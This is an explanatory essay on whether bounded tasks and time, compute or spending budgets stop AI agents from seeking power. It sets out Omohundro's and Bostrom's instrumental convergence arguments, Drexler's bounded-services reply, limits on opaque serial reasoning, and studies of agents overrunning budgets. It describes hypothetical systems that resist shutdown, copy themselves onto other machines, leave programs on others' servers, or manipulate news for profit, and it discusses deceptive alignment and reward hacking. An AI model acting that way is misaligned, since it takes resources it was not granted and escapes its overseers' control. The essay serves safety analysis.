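# Do bounded time and compute budgets keep AI services from seeking power?

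## What are instrumental drives, and what is a bounded AI service?

An instrumental drive is a tendency to pursue a goal by seeking things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources, continued operation or influence. Since 2008, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems would have such drives whatever their makers asked of them, so even a system with a harmless goal could do harm in pursuing it. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied in 2019 that the argument applies to fewer systems than many of its readers had assumed. He wrote that practical work consists almost entirely of tasks that have, or could have, limited scope and duration, and that a system doing such a task with limited resources has no use for power beyond the task.

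### Why different goals lead to the same means

A final goal is something one wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something one wants because it helps with something else. An instrumental goal is convergent if people or machines with widely different final goals all have reason to adopt it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Few people file one for its own sake, but a baker, a violinist and a sailor all have reason to, because the trouble that follows from not filing would get in the way of baking, performing and sailing.

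The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already applied this reasoning to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviors follow from the robot's goal even though the goal doesn't mention them, because the robot can't play chess when it is turned off and can look further ahead in each game with more hardware. Some of his listeners objected that he was attributing human psychology to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) maintained that the logic holds for anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria.

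Bostrom gave the idea the name it now goes by, the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain things, in his statement of it, raise the chances of reaching one's goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. "Agent" here means anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. He discusses five such means:

- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists tomorrow can go on working for a goal that reaches beyond tomorrow, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.
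- Preservation of the goal. If someone changes an agent's goal, the agent will stop working for the present one. In an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.
- Better cognition. Sharper reasoning and more information improve decisions about almost anything.
- Better technology. More efficient tools and algorithms turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
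- Resources. Space, time, matter and energy serve almost any project. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalls a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made around 1990: an agent could serve even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom found the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge that a person resists by willpower, and we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their taxes. The thesis is about reasons, and a reason to get something has to be weighed against the effort and resources needed to get it. An agent with no easy way to gather resources may do best to gather none, and one with reliable expert advice may have little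 need to become more intelligent. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The argument also has conditions. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future, and Omohundro excludes a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. The agent must also choose its actions by their expected effect on the goal. In a talk on the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system would come to do this by improving itself, whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or something else, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in a circle, paying for every trip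 and never ending up better off by their own standards. A system able to inspect its own workings would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. This argument describes how an ideal decision maker would behave, and Omohundro did not base it on experiments.

A system seeks power when, to accomplish its task, it acquires resources, access or influence beyond what it was granted. A chess program that uses up the hour of computing time its operator gave it is not seeking power, but it would be if it took over a neighbouring machine to get another hour.

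### What Drexler calls a service

Drexler wrote his report as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He wanted to replace the picture of a single superintelligent agent that improves itself and acts on the world in pursuit of its goal. He proposed starting instead from the systems AI developers were already producing, which could translate, recognise images or search the internet. He thought developing such systems could lead to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that together cover practically every task, including developing new services, without any one of them needing to be a general-purpose, self-improving agent.

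In the report, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk that preceded the report, adds that an AI system does something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". An AI service is therefore a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

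Drexler's standard example is machine translation. The system takes text in one language and produces text in another, and then the task ends. Drexler describes this task as episodic. An episode is one run of a task, after which the system starts afresh, and translating one document involves no planning for the next. He says that Google's neural translation system has no goal beyond translating a given sentence.

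A bounded task can require broad knowledge. Knowing chemistry helps a person translate a chemistry textbook, and a translator of novels has to understand people. Drexler imagines a translation system with superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, which he is willing to call superintelligent but not an agent. Mathematically, it is a function from one string of characters to another, which people apply repeatedly.

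The report gives an example of a system with an open-ended goal, which Drexler regards as dangerous. The system can read and write anywhere on the internet, and its objective is to maximize the net flow of money into certain accounts. No amount of money completes this task. Next year's income counts as well as today's, and almost anything in the world might affect it. Drexler suggests that the system could bet on a fall in some share price, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to cause the fall. Each of the five means on Bostrom's list would be useful to such a system, while it is hard to see what use a translator would have for any of them once it had finished the sentence.

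Some services are nonetheless agents. Drexler admits that "agent" has no sharp definition, and he uses it loosely for a system that plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. A self-driving car fits that description, but it is also a service, because its job is over once it has taken a passenger to a destination. The distinction that matters to his argument is therefore between goals that end and goals that do not, and agents can have either kind.

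### Training, run time, agents and budgets

Modern AI systems gain their abilities through training. Developers run the system on a very large number of examples or practice attempts, measure how well it does each time, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so it does a little better. Drexler describes a multilingual version of Google's translation system that had 278 million parameters and could translate in both directions between twelve pairs of languages. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, developers measure performance with a score called a reward.

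At run time, also called inference, people use the finished system, and its parameters normally stay fixed. Drexler emphasizes this separation between learning and use, which he thinks people overlook because humans learn as they work. He points out that a brilliant engineer would still be brilliant at engineering if a drug stopped them from forming long-term memories. AI developers routinely build systems that work this way. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, and a system trained by reinforcement learning keeps using its skills without receiving any reward. Developers can also use far more computation to build a system than it needs for a typical job. However, Drexler lists learning from experience as optional for AI systems, so a developer could still build one that keeps learning while it works.

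Developers now commonly use "AI agent" to mean a system that acts in a loop with tools. It is usually built around a language model, a system trained to continue text. The model reads a description of the task and writes a next step, such as a web search, a computer command or a change to a file. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes another step, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or something stops it. The model's parameters need not change during the loop, but the growing text lets the agent find out partway through an episode that its first approach has failed, or that a file contains a password, and act on that information. A translation system that maps one string to another has much less opportunity to do this.

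The loop stops when the model ends it or when the system reaches its budget, which is a limit on what it may use for a task, whether time, serial steps, compute (the amount of calculation), money or actions. For example, someone who asks an agent to fix a bug in a program might allow it half an hour, 200 steps and five dollars' worth of computing. An agent can reach one of these limits while still well within another. All three apply when the agent runs, not to the computation used to train the model.

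### The disputed claim

The disputed claim is that an AI system with a bounded goal and bounded means has nothing to gain from seeking power, however capable it is. Drexler's reason is that acquiring more power than the task requires would take effort and bring no benefit.

That sentence includes two kinds of bound, one on the goal and one on the means. In a task with a bounded goal, the system's objective gives no value to anything outside a stated scope or after a stated end. A budget bounds the means by limiting what the system may use along the way. Drexler's phrases tend to combine the two, and "duration" in particular can refer to either. It can mean that the objective gives no value to anything that happens after five o'clock, or that somebody will switch the system off at five o'clock.

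An agent with a modest goal can still have a use for unlimited resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose whole aim is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but it always adds a little, so if the agent loses nothing by checking, it has a use for any amount of equipment. A noon deadline would make the task bounded in the full sense, but the agent would still have a use for more equipment until noon.

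An agent can also have limited means but an unlimited goal. Suppose an agent gets one hour of computing time and an instruction to maximize a company's profits for as long as the company exists. The agent stops after an hour, but profits made ten years later still count toward its goal. It can therefore advance that goal by setting up something within the hour that keeps earning money afterward, such as a program left running on somebody else's server.

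## Why would a bounded task leave a system nothing to gain from power?

Drexler's argument concerns systems whose goals end, unlike that of the profit-maximizing agent. He develops it over several chapters of the 2019 report without setting it out in one place. Its steps are these:

1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (About goals.)
2. A system of any intelligence can therefore have a goal that ends, such as translating one sentence. (About goals.)
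3. The means on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources, help with goals of indefinite scope and duration. (About goals.)
4. In a bounded task, a system that pursues those means for the longer term gains nothing by it and wastes resources. (About costs.)
5. If developers optimize a system for a bounded task and count resource use as a cost, they remove abilities and behavior the task doesn't need. (About costs.)
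6. Practical work consists of bounded tasks, or people can divide it into them, and this includes the work of building and monitoring AI systems. (A prediction about how people will organize work.)
7. Developers will mostly build systems for bounded tasks, because systems with open-ended goals would offer them little extra. (A prediction about what people will build.)

The conclusion is that AI could become superhuman at every kind of practical work without any one system having a reason to seek power.

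The steps about goals are matters of definition and logic. Whether the steps about resource use hold depends on how developers measure performance, and the predictions could be wrong. Steps 1 to 4 support only the claim that a system can be as intelligent as you like and still have nothing to gain from power. Drexler also needs the steps about optimization, practical work and developers' choices to draw conclusions about the systems people will actually have.

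### Goals that end

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can serve any goal. People usually cite it to warn that a system could be far more intelligent than any person and still care only about paperclips. Drexler draws the more reassuring conclusion that intelligence doesn't give a system grand or long-lasting goals, just as it doesn't give it humane ones.

Omohundro expected capable systems to resolve inconsistencies in their preferences and become consistent pursuers of their goals, but a system can be perfectly rational in the sense of being consistent and have no ambitions. The usual mathematical support for his kind of reasoning is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet a few conditions of consistency, the agent acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and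 chose the action with the highest expected utility. Drexler accepts the theorem but points out that its conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once also meets them, because a single choice has nothing to contradict, whereas Omohundro's circling traveller makes several trips before the inconsistency shows.

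Bostrom claimed that the five means on his list are useful for "a wide range" of goals, and Drexler takes that phrase to imply a limit. Drexler finds the limit in a condition that Bostrom states in passing, that the agent's final goals "concern the future". On Drexler's reading, Bostrom's thesis covers goals of indefinite scope and duration, but not the goal of a system that only has to translate the current sentence. Making that system more intelligent doesn't widen its goal.

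"Concern the future" is a loose test, though. A sentence that will be ready in two seconds also lies in the future, and a system that could double its speed within the first second would finish sooner. Drexler more carefully says that pursuing *longer-term* means brings no net benefit. His claim covers means that help only after the task is over, so a system could still gain from means that help before then. This hardly matters for a single sentence, because almost nothing a system could acquire would help enough within two seconds to justify the effort, but it matters more for a task that takes a month.

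### What optimization removes

Optimizing a system means adjusting it until it scores as well as possible on some measure. Drexler argues that stronger optimization can make an AI system less dangerous when its task is bounded. Writers on AI risk have often treated it as more dangerous, but he thinks they had in mind open-ended goals and weak limits on resources. A car optimized for racing can't carry a load of passengers, and he expects optimization to narrow software in the same way, because abilities outside the task use up computation. The optimized parts of a system for developing AI, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", and an efficient translation system won't be able to plan a route for a car.

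He attaches conditions to this. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and the measure must assign costs both to resource use and to side effects that people care about. One way to write such a measure is

score = V − cR − wS

Here V is the value of the result, counting only what happens within the stated scope and before the stated end. R is the amount of resources the system uses, and S is the size of its side effects. Developers choose c and w to set how heavily to penalize R and S, respectively.

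Suppose a translation is worth 100 points and takes 5 units of computing. Another version of the system produces the same translation but also uses 3 units to copy itself to another machine. If developers don't penalize computing or copying, both versions score 100, and optimization favors neither. With a penalty of 1 point per unit of computing, the plain version scores 95 and the copying version 92. If developers also subtract 20 points for the unwanted copy, the copying version falls to 72.

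Drexler makes the same distinction in words. When the objective is bounded, remote and long-term effects add no value, so the system is indifferent to them and isn't optimized to bring them about. It prefers to stay within the task only when there are also costs, because stronger optimization then actively reduces unwanted effects.

The example assumes that the extra machine does nothing for the translation. If it raised the translation's value from 100 to 104, the copying version would score 96 before any charge for side effects, which is more than 95. The price on computing would then be too low to stop the system from copying itself, and only the charge for side effects could. That charge is hard to set, because someone has to decide which side effects matter and then detect them. Drexler suggests using a model that predicts what people would approve of, trained on the vast amount that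 people have written about one another's actions.

A price on computing is easier to apply. Developers can set it above the market price to shape the system they are building. Planning also uses computation, so Drexler expects such a price to discourage elaborate plans outside the task.

I'm least persuaded by the comparison with the race car. Forty seats slow a car down because they are heavy, but an extra ability in software can require few extra resources. Drexler's 2019 report describes a multilingual translation system from Google that had no more parameters than a system for a single pair of languages, yet came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair systems. Developers have since built language models that can translate, write programs and plan journeys with one set of parameters. Some tasks also need broad abilities, and optimization won't remove those. For example, the understanding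 of people that helps a system translate novels would also help it manipulate people.

Drexler makes a narrower claim about behavior, which doesn't depend on the comparison. He argues that competitive systems have to deliver results with limited time and resources, so they might perform tasks that nobody knows about, but those tasks won't be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out irrelevant behavior that uses almost no time or resources, or behavior that uses a lot of them and helps with the task. For example, taking over a neighbouring machine to finish a job faster may take a lot of resources, but it is relevant to the job.

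### Does practical work come in bounded pieces?

Drexler argues that even work that seems to have no end consists of separate tasks, each with a scope and a deadline. For example, even if each translation is a bounded task, someone has to keep the translation service running, improve it and decide what to offer next. Drexler treats providing a service as one task and developing the system that provides it as another. He also counts as separate tasks consulting users about what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring their quality, collecting data across tasks and upgrading the systems.

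A translation system therefore has no need to make itself a better translator, because improving it is a job for a development service. Development is itself a service, so development services can improve one another, and Drexler calls the resulting regress "loopy, not infinite". Designing an AI system for a given task, on given machines and in a reasonably short time, doesn't require open-ended activity in the world either.

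Dividing the work into bounded tasks is a good answer to the worry that comprehensive services would need one permanent, self-improving agent. A hospital can stay open for a century although every operation, delivery and staff rota in it has an end. But the hospital also has a lasting purpose, and somebody has to keep choosing the next task to serve it. Dividing the work doesn't settle who or what makes those choices.

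Drexler writes that practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded, which is partly an observation about existing work and partly a claim about what people could choose to do. He acknowledges elsewhere that his model of AI development is part description and part recommendation. He also sets aside goals that are explicitly about optimizing the world, and says only that it is hard to find bounded human goals that another kind of system would serve better.

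One of Drexler's own examples shows that even ordinary products can have objectives without a natural end. He describes XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives include keeping conversations going for as long as possible. No length of conversation completes that task. Its makers could choose to cap each conversation, but the task itself doesn't require a cap. On whether developers will choose such limits, he thinks the practical incentives to build open-ended agents are surprisingly weak.

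### Tropisms without a will

Drexler concedes that even if every service were bounded, the economy of services as a whole would tend to acquire all five of the things on Bostrom's list. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth toward light, because he thinks the economy could preserve or enlarge itself without planning to.

He finds a local cause for each tendency:

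- Self-preservation. Most working systems avoid destroying themselves. Self-driving cars do, although missiles don't. Software generally escapes the scrapheap by being useful.
- Preservation of the goal. Security services protect other software from tampering. They also make it possible to upgrade or replace that software, so they don't simply preserve what they protect.
- Better cognition. AI research produces more intelligent systems, but most of its tasks are separate from the tasks those systems will perform.
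- Better technology. Competition improves hardware and software through a great many loosely connected projects, each with its own end.
- Resources. Systems typically acquire resources by providing something of value, although Drexler notes that they can also do so by theft or fraud.

Drexler compares the result to the global economy, which already pursues all five. The market isn't an agent with a will, though people sometimes find it useful to talk about what it "wants". He accuses some writers on AI risk of defending the modest claim that large systems show such tendencies, then treating it as proof that these systems have the properties of a willful agent. He also rejects as circular the idea that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to pursue power, because it would already have to be an agent to act for that reason.

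I think he is right about the circularity. But his distinction is about how a tendency arises and doesn't settle how much harm it does. If thousands of bounded services together acquire most of a scarce resource, the people who lose it are as badly off as if someone had planned it.

### Drexler's caveats

Drexler still thinks AI services could be dangerous. Services can in principle do anything, so people could combine them to build a dangerous general-purpose agent, and highly capable development services would make this easier. He also worries that such agents could appear unintentionally. Evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures, and evolutionary pressures on AI systems might do the same. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and he takes some comfort in this because researchers would learn about such problems from experience and wouldn't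 meet a world-changing agent without warning.

He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, so calling the parts services does not rule out agent-like behavior. He calls for research into designs that make combined services stable, reliable and transparent, and for research that uses the theory of agents to find out which combinations might start to behave like agents.

Drexler thinks people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, are a particularly difficult problem. In current practice, the developer, the training process and the trained system are separate, which gives people several places to intervene. But a builder can merge them, and Drexler says that having ways to control a system does not rule out accidents or abuse.

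### From budgets to what training selects for

The 2019 argument treats a system's task as its goal with little justification. People choose the task, but training might leave the system with aims that nobody chose. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) puts much more weight on what training selects for and much less on budgets.

Drexler compares training with biological evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that die before reproducing leave no descendants, so animals' abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, designs, training methods and data by how well the resulting system performs its tasks, not by whether it survives. They can also start copies of a system when they need them and stop them afterward. When many copies pool their experience, the knowledge lasts even after individual copies are stopped. Drexler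 thinks breeding domestic animals is a closer comparison than evolution in the wild, because breeders select for usefulness and often make the animals worse at surviving on their own.

Drexler calls the resulting behavior responsive agency, meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and doesn't start projects of its own. He also adds to his reading of Bostrom the condition that a system must act on a final goal, not merely reason about one. A language model can explain why an agent might resist being turned off without itself having any goal that would lead it to resist.

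The comparison with evolution persuasively explains why AI systems needn't value survival for its own sake. It doesn't answer Omohundro, though, because nobody had built a desire for survival into his chess robot either. Drexler replies to such cases that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to "want" to play often, or at all. Whether this is true of a given system depends on what it learned, which we can't determine from the training objective alone.

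Drexler acknowledges in a note that AI systems can come to pursue goals, including their own preservation, through reinforcement learning in which they interact with an environment, or through a design that keeps a goal in place over time. He also warns about economic pressure on AI systems and companies. Language models can also come to pursue such goals because they learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Drexler calls these cases contingent agency, and argues that developers can change such behavior more easily than they could change a drive around which the whole system was organized. Experiments can test that claim, which matters more now that developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents that work with tools.

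In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In it, he says he is not claiming that AI systems can't pursue goals or that capable systems are automatically safe, and he accepts that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions. He adds that his opponents bear a heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that dangerous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only to show that some designs avoid it.

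An example of a safe design is a fair reply to anyone who says that power-seeking is inevitable. But people can worry that power-seeking is likely without thinking it inevitable, and the example doesn't tell us how often people will use the design. *The Resource Frame* also contains a claim about what current AI development produces by default, and that claim needs evidence about the systems developers actually train.

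The revised essay also departs from the race car comparison. In 2019 Drexler expected optimization to remove the abilities a task didn't need. The revised essay instead describes systems that carry out tasks within scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". A system can keep all its abilities, and the limits apply to what it is allowed to do and use.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's retrospective on two years of essays, repeats the older argument that bounded tasks don't give rise to convergent instrumental goals, because finishing an assignment on time and on budget isn't an open-ended objective. It adds that optimization in such a task means using as few resources as possible. That is true if the assignment has a fixed standard and using resources counts against the system. But a system asked for the best translation possible within an hour has a reason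 to use the whole hour.

The retrospective also states that a system persistently pursuing unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, and might get around the limits people set. Drexler maintains that such goals depend on design choices and on how tasks are structured. He proposes that people choose among competing plans before separate systems carry out the bounded tasks. In a note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he lists remaining risks, which he describes as problems of engineering and governance. They include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while concealing a different goal. Deceptive alignment is the more serious problem for his argument, because such a system could accept a bounded task while pursuing a goal that continues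 after the task ends.

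## What can be limited: time, steps, compute or actions?

Drexler's services work "in bounded time with bounded resources", a phrase that covers several limits with quite different effects. An operator who gives an agent eight hours, for example, hasn't limited how many copies of the agent can work during those hours. Operators can cap at least five quantities:

- Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock between the start and the end of a task. A cap on it leaves open how many machines work during that time and how fast they run.
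- Serial steps are computations that have to happen in order, because each one needs the result of the one before. Capping them limits how long a chain of reasoning can get, but not how many chains can run side by side.
- Total compute is all the calculation added together. For language models, people usually count it in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A cap on the total leaves open whether the system spends it on one long chain of reasoning or many short ones.
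- Actions are what a system does through its tools, such as running a search or sending an email. A cap on their number leaves open how much each one achieves.
- Money can pay for any of the others. A spending cap leaves open what the system buys.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026), a study of how well agents estimate the resources they will use, separates internal budgets, mainly the tokens a model uses to reason, from external budgets, such as the money, time and warehouse space its actions commit. A cap on one can leave the other almost unlimited. For instance, an agent needs only a few dozen tokens to write a purchase order for a million dollars' worth of steel.

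### Converting one limit into another

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second and its operator pays $10 per million tokens. These round numbers are illustrative and ignore the cost of the text the agent reads. In eight hours, one agent writes 1.44 million tokens and costs $14.40. A thousand agents working in parallel do 8,000 agent-hours of work in the same eight hours, about as many hours as a person works in four years of full-time employment. They write 1.44 billion tokens and cost $14,400.

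If the operator also caps spending at $100, one agent would need more than 55 hours to reach the cap, so the eight-hour deadline stops it first. The thousand agents reach the cap in 200 seconds, long before the deadline. Eight hours is therefore a tight limit only if something else limits the number of agents.

The thousand agents may still achieve far less than one agent would in 8,000 hours, because some parts of a job have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that parallel work can gain:

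speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the job that agents can divide among themselves, and N is the number of agents. If p is 95%, 10 agents finish the job 6.9 times faster than one agent, 100 agents 16.8 times faster, and 1,000 agents about 19.6 times faster. No number of agents can make it 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. In eight hours, 1,000 agents can finish a job of this kind that would take one agent about 157 hours.

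Once there are many agents, the share p matters more than their number. A thousand agents do a job that is 99.9% parallel about 500 times as fast as one agent, but they do a job that is half parallel not quite twice as fast. Searching a million files for a password is close to the first kind, while negotiating with a supplier who answers one email a day is closer to the second, or even less parallel.

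The law leaves out the effort of coordinating a thousand agents, so a real team would do worse than the formula predicts. It also assumes that the job stays the same size. A larger team might take on a larger job, such as reading every document in an archive instead of a sample, and a larger share of that work may be possible to do in parallel.

### Reasoning that has to happen in order

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A machine with enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 10 rounds. The total compute is still 1,023 additions, but only 10 of them have to happen one after another. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, however, a thousand searchers reach the treasure no sooner than one fast searcher does.

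Long chains of reasoning often resemble the treasure hunt. An agent with a budget of a million tokens could write one chain of a million tokens or a thousand separate chains of a thousand. An argument that needs 50,000 tokens in a fixed order fits into the first arrangement but not the second. The agent could continue unfinished work from one chain in another, but those chains would then run in sequence. A cap on total compute limits serial steps only loosely, because a single chain can use the whole budget. A cap on serial steps limits the length of the chain however much compute the system has.

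Language models have a built-in limit of this kind. To write each token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another, though each layer does a lot of arithmetic in parallel. The model then adds the token to its input and starts again from the first layer. In the standard design, results from the last layers can get back to the first only through the written text. Reasoning that needs more steps than one pass allows therefore has to go through this text, called the model's chain of thought.

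Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this observation into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as written text. To calculate it, they break the model's arithmetic into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest path between readable points. The count is roughly how long the calculation would take with unlimited processors. A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most 9. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest.

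Shallow computation may be a poor way to plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result in complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes is among the problems that computers can solve efficiently but shallow circuits can't. They infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single pass. This matters because power-seeking usually takes a plan. But the result is about how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and it doesn't show whether any particular plan needs more than 11,662 steps. A model could also learn a plan in training and only have to recall it.

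Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more exact rule for which steps count as readable, and an approximate formula for the depth of a standard model:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers), and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the width adds only about 5% to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper by increasing its width.

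Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in models with public parameters, and that none of those that reason in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Developers have instead let models write longer chains of thought. Written messages between agents don't increase depth at all, because each message is a readable step.

Designs that feed a model's internal numbers back to its first layer without turning them into text would remove this limit, because the depth of each pass adds to the last. A thousand such passes through the 60-layer model above would have a depth of about 4.9 million. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, though they consider the cause unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth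 of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning, either. The 2026 definition counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human writing, even if later training has garbled it. The measure describes how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, which developers determine when they design the model. For an individual task, the operator can limit only the written steps, by capping the tokens in each response.

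### How operators set limits on agents

The AI company Anthropic offers settings for its Claude models that range from suggestions to enforced maximums. Its guide for programmers, *Effort*, describes five levels, from "low" to "max", that influence how much a model thinks and writes. Lower levels also lead to fewer tool calls. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model on a low setting will still think about a problem that is hard enough.

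Operators can also give some Claude models a token budget for a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model sees a running countdown, which covers its thinking, its tool calls, the results it reads and its final answer. In the guide's example, an agent with 100,000 tokens checks software for security problems. It writes 5,000 tokens, reads 2,800 tokens of results, writes another 4,000, reads 1,200 more and writes a report of 6,000. That uses 19,000 tokens and leaves 81,000.

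This budget is advisory, so the model may overrun it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. If the budget is obviously too small, the model may refuse the task or do only part of it. A separate hard cap cuts off a response at a maximum number of tokens, but it applies to each request to the model. An agent's loop can include many requests, so this cap alone limits the length of each step but not the number of steps.

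Anthropic's *CLI commands* lists an option that limits how many turns the company's command-line agent takes when it runs without a person at the keyboard. Ordinary software can also enforce a timeout, which stops a program after a set time whatever it is doing. A timeout on the agent may not stop other programs the agent has started.

A spending limit can also be a hard cap, or nearly so. In *Budgets*, a tutorial from Anthropic, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a cap of ten cents, asked it to research a software market, and told it to continue until it was confident that its report was complete. After a script and ten web searches, the session paused with 13.7 seconds of activity and 12 cents spent. It exceeded the cap because the platform checks the total between requests to the model, so a request that takes spending over the cap still finishes. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued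 where it had stopped and finished the report for $1.83.

The demonstration shows that the number of actions may reveal little about the amount of work. Someone who counted only the script would have recorded one action, whereas the session log recorded eleven. The cap also covers only the price of the tokens that the agent and any helper agents use, so it wouldn't stop an agent with access to a credit card from spending money elsewhere. It applies to each session separately, so ten sessions capped at $5 each can spend $50.

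### Do agents use a stated budget well?

Telling an agent its budget can have little effect on how much it uses. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents difficult research questions and a maximum number of web searches. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It tended to stop when it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck, regardless of how many searches it had left.

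The researchers then showed the agent its remaining budget after every step. With a limit of 10 searches, it answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as the 12.6% it got with a limit of 100 and no reminders, and it cost about a third less. Reminders also improved accuracy for the two other models they tried, mostly by one to three percentage points. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

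Agents also overspend. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) set a price for each tool, gave agents a fixed budget, and updated them on the budget after every call. Strong models often exceeded it because they kept retrying failed calls or exploring unproductively. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) varied the price per call stated in the prompt. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they systematically exceeded the budget, and some still did so often at more than $50 per call.

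Part of the problem is that agents misjudge how much they still need. Lin and colleagues recorded five models working without a budget on four kinds of task, including puzzles, programming and managing a warehouse. They then returned each model to successive points in its run and asked how much more it would use, or whether the task had become impossible. On every kind of task, every model underestimated its remaining use more often than it overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, the models still judged the task feasible in more than 70% of their answers after using 60% of the budget, and they typically gave warnings only in the last fifth.

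Better performance on the tasks didn't bring much better estimates. On a search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its predicted range for remaining resource use contained the true value only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. The estimates were still useful, because stopping a run when the model judged its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, though it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

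These experiments show that a budget written into an agent's instructions can't be relied on as a safety limit, so software outside the agent has to enforce it. The overruns don't amount to power-seeking, since an agent that retries a broken tool until it exceeds its budget is doing the task badly. The experiments also didn't test whether agents would try to get their budgets raised.

### An end date and a ceiling on value

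The goal, as well as the means, can be bounded in more than one way. With a finite horizon, results after a certain time count for nothing. With a ceiling, or bounded utility function, total value can never exceed some maximum.

Suppose a theater asks an agent to sell tickets. "Sell as many as you can by Friday" sets a finite horizon but no ceiling, if the theater can keep adding performances. Extra advertising helps this agent as long as it brings in buyers before Friday, however many tickets the agent has already sold. "Sell the 500 seats for the final performance", with no date for that performance, sets a ceiling but no horizon. If the agent already expects to sell 495 seats, extra advertising, money or computing can be worth at most five more tickets to it, but there is no date after which such help becomes useless.

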